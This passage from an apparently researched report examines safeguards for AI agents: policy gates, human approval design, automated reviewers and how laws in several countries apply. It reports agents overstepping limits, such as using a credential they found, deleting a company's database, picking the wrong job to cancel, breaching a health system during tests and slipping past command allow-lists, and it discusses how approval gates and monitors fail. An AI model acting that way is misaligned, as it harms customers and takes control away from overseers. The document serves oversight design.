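Meijer adds a frame condition to the deletion tool, so that it removes only files matching the pattern it receives, and concludes that the plan to delete every text file now fails. But the plan would still pass under the specification as printed, because the tool would delete exactly the files that match "all text files" and the user's task requires only that the two named files be gone. The task needs a frame condition too. If a specialist can leave this out of a two-file example, a retailer's staff could easily leave it out of a specification for refunds, which would have to cover other orders,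 stock levels, customer accounts and the sales ledger.

Some limits also can't be proved in advance. Whether a refund would exceed the daily limit depends on the refunds issued before it, so the retailer would still need a gate when the plan runs. Meijer accepts that checks before and during execution are often used together. The article reports no experiments, and Meijer acknowledges that nobody has formally measured how writing a full plan first affects an agent's usefulness.

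### Writing correct policies

Gates have the same weakness as proofs, because they enforce whatever policy someone has written, even if it is wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent for this, because its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and people can easily make mistakes when writing them.

Even a short rule can contain a mistake. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains the company's policy language with an example rule that lets only a user called John use a refund tool, and only for refunds of "$500 or less". The code beneath allows only amounts below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. This mistake is harmless, but one that allowed refunds above the intended limit would not be. The example also doesn't cap total refunds over time. Millstone and colleagues note that AWS has an extension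 for such caps, but a deployer has to know that it needs a cap.

Software can help write the rules. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a gate that lets staff write rules in plain English, which software then converts into code. AWS checks the result for rules that are invalid, too loose or too strict. These checks can catch a rule that permits everything, but not a $500 limit that the retailer meant to be $50. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats reliably translating ordinary language into enforceable policy as an unsolved problem.

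A gate also needs a description of what a tool's inputs and results mean. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular open-source servers declared the format of their results. For the rest, someone has to write a description before a gate can reliably remove a customer's address from a reply, and update it whenever the tool changes.

These difficulties are a good reason to use narrow tools and short rules, but a weaker reason to rely on instructions to the model. An instruction must also be correct, and the model may still ignore it. A mistake in a gate's rule is also easier to find and fix, because the gate makes the same decision whenever the call, the rule and the facts are the same.

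### Command lines and browsers

Fine-grained rules work poorly for tools that can do almost anything. Cursor lets companies list commands that need no approval, but warns that the list is "best-effort, not a security boundary", because an agent may find a way round it. *ActPlane* partly addresses this by enforcing its rules in the operating system, where it can also monitor programs that the agent starts indirectly. However, software at that level has access to files and connections, and may not be able to distinguish a refund from any other web request.

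Browsers are even harder to restrict. Progent's rules compare text and numbers, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the rules don't work for an agent that clicks on a screen. A click at the same position could open a help page or confirm a payment, depending on what is on the screen. Shi and colleagues suggest limiting clicks to certain regions of the screen, but have not built this. Cursor offers enterprise customers a cruder limit, a list of websites that the agent's browser may visit.

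The retailer can avoid much of the problem by giving the agent a refund tool instead of a browser logged in to the payment company's website. If a job needs a command line, the retailer can put the agent on a separate machine with no live credentials and a short list of permitted connections. The gate then controls what leaves the machine and doesn't have to interpret every command run on it.

### Gates that people switch off

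People may turn off an approval step that interrupts them too often. Cursor asks for approval before every terminal command by default, but users can disable this. Its documentation says that approving every action is tedious and that most teams prefer software that blocks dangerous operations automatically.

Jing's experiment shows that a stricter setting can add interruptions without adding safety. When Jing blocked actions marked "ask" as well as those marked "deny", all eight harmless programs stopped working, and the change prevented no further harm. Comments and other standard text in the test files had triggered the "ask" markings. Once Jing removed that text, the strict setting blocked nothing harmless. A user who ran into those refusals at work would probably have turned the gate off without looking for the cause.

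People can also weaken a gate gradually. When SEAGENT asks a user about an action, the user can choose to always allow that pattern, which creates a permanent exception that takes priority over other rules. An employee in a hurry could remove most of the protection this way within a few weeks.

Millstone and colleagues guard against this by dividing control of the policy. The person responsible for the data decides the most that any agent may do, and whoever builds an agent can only restrict it further. At the retailer, the finance manager could set the $50 limit, and the support team could lower it for a new agent but not raise it. The finance manager should also review the log of refusals regularly. If the gate keeps stopping legitimate refunds of $55, the manager can raise the limit to $60 before the support team looks for a way around it.

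## Designing human approval for high-consequence actions

When the policy gate holds a $180 refund, the money isn't paid until someone approves it. The retailer has to decide in advance which requests go to a person, who that person is, what information they see, how long they have to respond, what happens if they don't, and when more than one person must approve.

### What triggers a request

The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval, as the six cyber agencies advise. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, lists overeagerness and honest mistakes among the causes of dangerous actions. An overeager agent might use a credential it happened to find to finish the job, and a mistaken one might delete a shared resource that it takes for a test copy. Neither would have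 a reason to ask first, because neither has identified a problem, and an agent following an attacker's instructions has even less reason. If agents chose when to ask, they would tend to skip the cases that approval is meant to catch.

The agent can still be free to ask more often than the rule requires.

The trigger for human approval must also depend on what an action does, regardless of how the command is written. Anthropic's automated check, for example, treats a chain of commands as a single action and evaluates what any script written by the agent would do.

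### Who decides, and what they see

An approver needs to understand the action and have the authority to refuse it. A support supervisor can judge a refund but probably not a server restart. In *AI's human in the loop means you*, an opinion piece for The Next Web, McClune (2026) complains that AI systems penalise the person who is supposed to be able to override them. The retailer could make this worse by rating its supervisors on how quickly they clear the queue, because they would learn to say yes.

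The gate should write the request from the company's own records and leave out the agent's argument for it. Anthropic removes the agent's messages before its automated reviewer sees a case, so the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. In tests, the reviewer did worse when it also received those messages and the results of tool calls. Anthropic did not test this on people, but a fluent justification could sway them too.

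The request should also name the exact target. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. An approver who saw only "Cancel the user's job?" would have agreed. They would have had something to check if the request had shown the job's number and owner, and noted that the user had never specified that job.

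### Deadlines and second approvers

An approval should expire, because the facts behind it change. A refund that a supervisor approves on Monday may no longer be due if a colleague sends a replacement on Tuesday. Jing's earlier experiment showed why each approval should also be valid only once and only for the exact request the reviewer approved.

If nobody answers in time, the approval gate should block the action. Treating silence as consent would give the agent the most freedom when staff are busiest. Anthropic applies the same principle to its coding agent. After repeated blocks, the agent stops and asks the user. If it is running where it can't ask anyone, the software ends the run.

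Refusing by default does harm when an action is urgent, so the deadline and the backup should depend on the action. The table gives one possible set of choices for the retailer.

| Request | Approver | What they see | Deadline | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of $180 | Support supervisor | Order, delivery record, payment card, the customer's earlier refunds | One working day | A second supervisor gets it, then the gate refuses |
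| Server restart during opening hours | Engineer on call | Server, the services that depend on it, current traffic | Ten minutes | The gate alerts a second engineer, then refuses |
| Deletion of 4,000 customer records | Head of customer data and an engineer | Number and age of the records, a sample, proof of a working backup | Two days | The gate refuses |

The deletion needs two approvers because one wrong decision could harm thousands of customers. The second approver helps most when they decide without seeing the first one's answer, because otherwise each may assume the other has checked.

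### How many requests a person can handle

Suppose the retailer's agents take 2,000 actions a day and the gate holds 5 per cent of them for approval. At three minutes each, those 100 requests take five hours to review. If the gate holds 20 per cent, the 400 requests take 20 hours, which would occupy two and a half people for a full eight-hour day.

The sum also works in the other direction. If staff can spare H hours a day, the agents take N actions and each review lasts t minutes, the largest share the gate can hold is:

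share = 60H / (N × t)

With two hours to spare, the retailer's staff can review 40 requests at three minutes each, or 2 per cent of the total. If a proper check takes ten minutes, they can review 12, or 0.6 per cent. If the agents' work grows to 20,000 actions a day and the retailer hires no more reviewers, three-minute checks will cover only 0.2 per cent.

Those limits are tight but may be workable. In the sample of tool calls that Anthropic published in February 2026, 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. At that rate, the retailer would have 16 such actions a day, which would take 48 minutes to review. Its actual review load could differ a lot, because some irreversible actions need no approval and some reversible ones do.

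Averages also obscure the queues that form when many requests arrive at once. If a lorry breaks down and 40 refund requests arrive within a few minutes, a single supervisor will reach the last one two hours later.

A company that has more high-consequence actions than its staff can review could hire reviewers, take some tools away from the agent, or make more of the actions reversible so that they no longer need approval. It may be tempted to raise the threshold for requiring approval instead, but then the definition of a dangerous action would depend on the staffing budget.

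One approval can also cover many actions. A manager might approve a plan to refund the 60 customers whose parcels were on the lorry, and the gate would allow only those 60 refunds, at the recorded prices. The manager checks one list against the delivery records.

### Whether people catch errors

Human approval can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking it enough, or approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with repeated approvals.

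Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, expects people who approve agents' actions one after another to do well at first and poorly before long. He compares repeated approvals to alarms in an emergency room, where new staff run to every beep until enough false alarms teach them to stop. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, which draws on Brandwine's interview with The Register, adds that the same decline is well documented among firefighters and army pilots.

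Measurements from coding agents support this. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's engineering post reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97 per cent. Neither figure proves carelessness, because most of the requests were probably harmless and a careful reviewer would have accepted those too.

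A quarter of interactive sessions with the agent start with approval switched off. About 62 per cent of users have at some point switched approval off or told the agent to stop asking about terminal commands.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent once a tester had seen 50 or more requests.

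The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is a good reason to send people fewer requests. But testers who had seen only a few requests still missed about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation, and making approvals rare would not be enough.

If two reviewers each independently caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, together they would catch about 25 per cent. Adding the second reviewer would double the reviewing work and still leave about three-quarters of those commands unnoticed.

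The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code or money at risk. A finance manager who releases payments from the company's account has more to lose and knows the business, and so may do much better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it published the figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval as the default on most of its paid plans.

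Its data from real use support the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with an automated check. This evidence is weaker because a model graded the harm, the sessions came only from users who had agreed to share data, and people may choose different settings for different kinds of work.

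Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans for whole tasks, but 3 per cent of single actions. Many of the rejected plans may be matters of taste rather than danger, but the rejections suggest that users read the plans. This is another reason for the retailer to ask its manager about the whole lorry instead of 60 separate refunds.

Experienced users tend to approve fewer individual steps and instead supervise the agent, interrupting it more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Anthropic, whose February study produced this finding, cautions that the change may partly come from users adjusting a strict default to suit themselves. Interrupting works when a long coding task is drifting off course, but it would not have helped PocketOS, whose data were gone in nine seconds.

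### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's retail business would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* pointed out that Amazon had always reviewed code, but that a separate approval for AI-assisted work would be new.

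Amazon decided to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes after a series of failures. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) counts four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage that kept shoppers from checking out. *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* (Canadian Occupational Safety) gives reported losses of 120,000 orders on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March. Ars Technica (2026), in *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, reports that an internal briefing note listed several contributing factors, including new uses of generative AI for which "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established".

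Amazon disputed nearly all of this. It called reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools false, and said that only one of the incidents involved such tools and none involved AI-written code. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, it also told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior colleague's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. But Rogelberg also describes an email in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, reportedly set out that requirement. The public record doesn't show whether Amazon considered the rule and dropped it or the newspaper misread a narrower measure.

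The evidence is better for a different measure. Several outlets reported on internal documents that describe a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers changing those systems had to get extra approvals, document each change and pass automated reliability checks. Treadwell called this "controlled friction" in a document that NDTV quotes from Business Insider.

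The reset has a better trigger than a rule about AI-assisted changes. According to Amazon, such a rule would have applied to only one of that week's incidents, and it would depend on engineers declaring when they had used AI. The reset applies based on what a system does, which is easier to check, and it covers mistakes by engineers as well as by AI agents.

A sign-off rule would also be limited by reviewers' time. NDTV reports that AI let Amazon's engineers ship more code and that this caused problems in the usual reviews. If a senior engineer had eight colleagues who each made five AI-assisted changes a day, spending ten minutes on each change would take six hours and 40 minutes. The engineer would have little time left for other work, and the later reviews would probably be worse than the early ones.

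It is unknown whether either measure reduced outages. The reset should have ended around June 2026, and Amazon has published no comparison of failures before and after it.

### Doubts among financial regulators

Some bank regulators now doubt that banks can keep relying, as they long have, on a person to check what a system proposes. At a European Central Bank forum in June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that relying on a person to check every agent's action was "unlikely to be realistic". Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, describes the speech as a possible shift because the Bank of England had insisted for years that its existing framework could handle AI. Breeden also called for more sophisticated governance and accountability arrangements, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

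The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities but can't bind them, took a similar position that month in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report with 12 proposed practices. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the limits of human review at scale shaped the board's advice on oversight. Alexander's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (2026) reports that officials from both institutions had already suggested in May that overall accountability matters more than having a person check individual outputs.

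Firms had raised some of the same doubts. At three meetings the Bank of England held with banks and insurers in late 2025, participants said that agents challenge the idea of keeping a human in the loop, and several wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. The Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records these as the firms' views and not the Bank's own. Firms save money when they need fewer reviewers, but they may still be right about the volume.

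Other supervisors still press for human oversight. The European Banking Authority has been meeting national regulators to make sure bankers adequately oversee work they hand to AI, including repetitive back-office tasks, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026).

Breeden objects to human review of every action, and the arithmetic supports that objection. It doesn't count against approval for the few actions that could do serious harm. Defenders of approval can reply that it works when it is rare, informed and accountable. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught more before they had seen many requests, which is some evidence that approval works when it is rare. Users' greater willingness to reject whole plans is weaker evidence that it works when it is informed.

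Accountability is the hardest of the three to judge, because the testers had nothing at stake and no comparable figures exist for approvers with something at stake. Brandwine would rely on accountability instead of approval. He told The Register that each agent at Amazon has its own identity, that logs record whom it acted for, and that this person answers for the result even if they approved none of the steps. Clear ownership gives people a reason to set up their agents carefully. But it doesn't help a customer whose records are already gone, so it can't replace approval for irreversible harm to outsiders. Amazon also sells services for running agents, as Hembree notes, and those services are worth more to customers if the agents don't have to wait for a person's approval.

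Human approval can also hold the wrong person accountable. Hembree reports that IBM has called human checkpoints a form of "liability laundering", in which the company keeps the benefit of automation and the reviewer takes the blame. McClune proposes making review a real job for someone with the skill and power to say no. EU law requires much the same of the people who oversee high-risk AI systems, but McClune objects that nobody has explained how companies should meet this requirement.

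### Automated reviewers

If people can review only a small share of actions, a second model can check many more. Anthropic's Claude Code does this in its auto mode. Fixed rules allow read-only actions and edits inside the user's project, and a separate model checks most other actions against the user's requests and a list of forbidden categories. When the model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

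In the experiment with 1,053 testers, this check blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89 per cent). The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

The check did less well on real mistakes, missing 17 per cent of a set of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in Anthropic employees' sessions. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

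The check works in two stages, and their results show how hard it is to choose which actions a person should see. The first is a quick filter that leans towards blocking. It flagged 8.5 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of the real mistakes. The second checks the flagged actions more carefully, which cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. With the retailer's 2,000 actions a day, the filter alone would send people about 170 harmless requests, which would take eight and a half hours to review at three minutes each. Both stages together would send eight, which would take 24 minutes, but would let more of the dangerous actions through.

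An automated reviewer is still a model, so it doesn't replace human approval. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, three Claude models each faced 720 attacks using planted instructions, and none succeeded with the reviewer on. But fewer than one in a thousand succeeded with it off, so it's hard to credit the reviewer when the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks.

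Anthropic's engineers write that the check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. When the company made the check the default in August 2026, it still advised users to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

The retailer could follow that advice by letting the automated reviewer refuse any action but never approve one on the high-consequence list. Supervisors would then see fewer bad requests, but they might also trust whatever reached them, assuming the software had already checked it. To test for this, the retailer could copy Anthropic's experiment and occasionally add a harmless dummy request to the supervisors' queue, such as a refund to a card that doesn't match the order. If supervisors approve most of the dummies, the retailer has to improve the information they see or shorten the queue before it relies on their approval for real payments.

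## What existing law already requires

The retailer adopted all of its limits voluntarily. The country, the industry and the agent's purpose determine whether a law would have required them. PocketOS is a good test case because it was an ordinary business using a common tool. A law could have prevented its loss only by requiring it to restrict the credential its agent found, have a person approve the deletion, or keep a recent backup where the agent couldn't reach it.

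### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI systems mainly by their purpose. Most of its substantive duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. Examples of these systems in the European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan.

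The Act also bans nine practices, including social scoring and harmful manipulation. These are uses of AI rather than actions on a computer system, so the ban doesn't cover an agent that deletes backups or changes its own permissions.

*Article 14*, as the European Commission publishes it, requires the provider of a high-risk system (the company that puts it on the market) to design it so that people can monitor it, understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely, for example with a stop button. These measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias.

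A stop button would have come too late for PocketOS, but Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve an action before it takes effect. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, where two people must confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. That rule has its own exceptions for police and border control.

Deployers have their own duties under *Article 26*, also on the Commission's site. They must:

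- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it;
- monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk;
- keep the logs they control for at least six months;
- report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities.

The duty to follow the provider's instructions could limit access the most. A deployer breaks the law if it ignores an instruction to give an agent read-only access, but Article 26 doesn't require a narrow credential when the instructions don't mention access. The provider therefore largely decides how strict the rule is, although the deployer knows its own systems better.

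### When the duties start

Neither article applies yet. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment signed that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as surgical robots, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

The amendment cites late technical standards as one reason for the postponement. These standards are meant to show companies how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

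High-risk systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore install a high-risk agent in November 2027 and avoid the duties for years. Deployers often give agents new models and tools, so the exemption may depend on whether regulators treat such changes as significant.

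### Why an operations agent may fall outside the Act's main duties

Critical infrastructure is the category most likely to put an agent that runs servers or databases on the high-risk list. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the Commission's draft guidelines require a system to meet three conditions: it must be a safety component; it must help run a utility (water, gas, heat or power), road traffic or critical digital infrastructure; and a government must have designated the organisation using it as a critical entity.

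PocketOS's agent wouldn't meet the first condition, because the company used it for programming, not to protect anyone's safety. Software for car rental firms isn't in a listed sector either. The retailer's refund agent also wouldn't be covered.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, shows how narrow the high-risk category is. It includes a system that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, but not systems that manage trouble tickets or optimise the network. An agent doing those jobs might still be able to shut down services that thousands of businesses use. Under the 2026 amendment, a system used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or service efficiency doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

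The draft guidelines suggest that the Act does not cover lost data, because they concern components that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, and deleting a database leaves the building and the machines intact. A lawyer might still argue otherwise, because the Act's definition of a safety component includes one whose failure endangers the safety of "persons or property".

The Commission's examples also depend on whether a system acts. It excludes a system that warns an electricity control centre of a coming outage, partly because the system does "not act on itself" and a human operator decides what to do. That reasoning would not cover an agent that switched grid loads by itself.

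General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk if its provider markets it for almost any use without consistently excluding high-risk ones. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. Many general-purpose agents could therefore count as high-risk, but a provider can avoid this by clearly describing narrower uses in all its materials, without removing any of the agent's permissions.

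A deployer can also take on a provider's duties by changing a system's purpose to a high-risk one. The retailer would do this if it used a general agent to rank job applicants. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines apply similar reasoning to linked agents whose combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. By that reasoning, the retailer would still have these duties if it gave one agent the CVs and another the ranking.

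The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's top court has the final word on what the Act means. The Act doesn't define an agent. In 2025 the European lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky warned that its definition of an AI system might not capture agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). According to the law firm ECIJA, the Commission has since confirmed that the Act covers agents (*European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA*, 2026; the title is mistranslated). But in *How Are AI Agents Addressed within the AI Act*, the Commission calls its regulatory considerations "only preliminary at this stage".

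*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that providers of systems outside the high-risk list must still make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, and must mark synthetic content so that software can recognise it. Under these transparency duties, the retailer's customers would know that an agent was handling their refund, but the duties would not limit the refund.

### The dispute of September 2026

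By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all disclosed that models had reached real systems during tests. Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that a European Commission spokesperson, when asked whether Europe needed new safeguards, said the EU already had "everything in place".

The Commission was relying on a different part of the Act, which covers developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. These developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

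Several specialists doubted that these powers reach far enough. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around putting products on the market. It is unclear how the AI Office can use its powers when an unreleased model damages a real system during a test. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher in Dublin, pointed out that a company can simply say it has switched to another model, and suggested that regulators clarify whether they could restrict a model's internet access until its developer fixes a problem.

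Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act in the European Parliament, thinks the AI Office has the powers but lacks the staff, expertise and political support to use them. The EU's record so far gives his view some support, since the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required after an incident in May.

The Commission has not changed its position. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, called the Act a strong basis for dealing with AI bots. A month later, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

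Both sides are mainly arguing about developers. If the Commission is right, the Act could require a laboratory to limit its own agent's internet access. That safeguard was missing in the Medicare case, although that breach happened in Australia. But PocketOS didn't develop a model, so even under the broadest reading of its powers, the AI Office could not have required PocketOS to store its credentials more carefully.

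### United States

The United States has no general rule on what an agent may access, and NIST's guidance on agents is voluntary.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 applies to critical infrastructure that an AI system controls wholly or partly. The deployer must have a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The Act leaves the contents of the policy largely to the deployer, so a power company could comply without putting any particular action off limits. The Act also wouldn't apply to a company like PocketOS, which doesn't run critical infrastructure.

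California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. AB 316, which took effect at the same time, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Under AB 316, if a rental firm sued a company in PocketOS's position, the company couldn't argue that the agent had acted on its own. It could still argue that it had taken reasonable care or that its hosting provider was at fault.

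AB 316 makes it riskier for a company to go without safeguards if someone harmed has grounds to sue, but it doesn't require any safeguards.

### Australia

Australia has the most specific official wording on AI agents, but it applies to government agencies. The agent addendum to the government's technical standard for AI separates what agencies "must" do from what they "should" do.

Agencies must give each agent its own identity and only the access it needs, and prevent it from giving itself more access. They must also set minimum technical requirements for kill switches, which shut an agent down. They are advised, but not required, to list the tools each agent needs, block the rest and maintain approvals for high-impact tools.

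The Australian Government requires agencies to make a person accountable for what each AI agent does and to enable people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. But an agency may have a person either "in the loop", taking part in decisions, or "on the loop", watching and stepping in. Under the second option, an agency could let an AI agent delete records while someone monitors it.

The addendum words these instructions as mandatory, using "must", but it names no statute, inspector or penalty and puts no duty on private companies. If an agency had run the PocketOS agent, the standard would have prohibited its overly permissive token.

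The Medicare breach has led the Australian government to plan wider rules. In September 2026, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that laws starting in 2027 might require companies to report breaches. By November, the plans had grown to include a new regulator, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also mentioned "significant penalties".

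Australia's published commitment on AI incident reporting is more cautious than the headlines. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not release the review's findings. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the recommendation on reporting is to "consider" making it mandatory and time-bound. Reporting would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents.

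A reporting law could have shortened the delay before the warning, though it would not have limited OpenAI's agent. A 72-hour deadline, counted from 12 August, when OpenAI had documented the breach internally, would have brought the warning forward by 26 days, but it would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach.

The review also asked for options for a "failure to prevent" offence, which could do more to encourage limits. Australia's main offence of unauthorised access to data requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised, which is hard to prove when an agent acts unexpectedly. Australia already has a failure-to-prevent offence for foreign bribery, and a company can defend itself by proving that it had adequate procedures. If the AI offence worked the same way, a company that used a policy gate and restricted its agent's internet access would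 have a much better defence than one that relied only on instructions to the agent.

### China and Singapore

China's 2023 measures on generative AI are binding, but they cover services offered to the public and exempt organisations that use the technology without offering such a service. They therefore do not apply to a company whose agent works only on its own database.

Older Chinese laws come closer. The Cybersecurity Law requires organisations that run networks to back up important data and keep network logs for at least six months. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires companies to set reasonable permissions for handling personal information. Neither law was written with agents in mind, but a Chinese company in PocketOS's position could have broken both, because its bookings would have contained customers' details and the only backup it held itself would have been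 three months old.

Singapore took the opposite approach with its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the government's media and technology agency published in January 2026. The framework is specific to agents and voluntary. It advises organisations to restrict an agent's tools and data, and to require human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions. Following it would probably have saved PocketOS's database. Singapore's data protection law is binding but much less specific, requiring reasonable security arrangements for personal data.

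### Data protection and cybersecurity

The GDPR, Europe's main data protection law, covers more of this subject than the AI Act does. It treats the accidental loss or destruction of personal data as a breach even if no outsider sees the data. Article 32 requires security that matches the risk, including, where appropriate, the ability to restore access to personal data quickly after an incident.

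An EU company that lost its customers' bookings as PocketOS did would struggle to defend having only a three-month-old backup. It might also have to explain why a token for managing web addresses could delete a database. But Article 32 is outcome-based and doesn't name approval or least privilege, so a company may not find out that its safeguards were inadequate until after a loss.

In 2023, in a case about a breach at Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's top court ruled that the organisation responsible for the data has to prove that its security measures were appropriate, although a breach alone doesn't prove that they were inadequate. A deployer can do this more easily with a record of the gate's decisions than with only the agent's explanation.

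The GDPR protects only data about identifiable people. If an agent deleted a retailer's stock records, the shop might have to close for a week, but the deletion wouldn't breach Article 32.

NIS2, an EU directive on cybersecurity in important sectors, fills part of this gap. It requires the organisations it covers, including many cloud providers, to control access and manage backups. Lawmakers were still negotiating changes to both laws in August 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case.

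### Banks

The closest binding match to the proposed rules is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires firms to limit access to what approved activities require, and to test and approve changes to their computer systems before implementing them. When firms restore backup data using their own systems, those systems must be separate from the original system.

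DORA's technical rules go further, requiring firms to assign access by least privilege and to separate duties so that nobody gets a combination of permissions that could defeat the controls. Even if the rules don't mention agents, a bank that gave an agent a token for its whole hosting account would have trouble showing that it followed least privilege. The duty to approve changes is looser, because a bank could approve the software change that connects an agent without approving each action the agent then takes.

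Other financial regulators set similar duties. New York's cybersecurity rules make financial firms limit users' privileges to what their jobs require. British banks must set a maximum tolerable disruption for each important service and be able to stay within it, but they can choose their own safeguards.

PocketOS wasn't a financial firm, so none of this would have applied to it directly. A supplier may still have to meet such standards if a bank writes them into its contract.

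### Contract and negligence

Even where no regulation applies, a deployer may have to pay for damage its agent causes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, observes that people are applying contract, negligence and product liability law to agents by analogy, with inconsistent results. It advises deployers to assume they will be liable unless a contract clearly provides otherwise.

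A small Canadian case supports that advice. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a bereavement discount. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found the airline negligent and awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information, but a company has even less reason to disclaim responsibility for an agent that acts.

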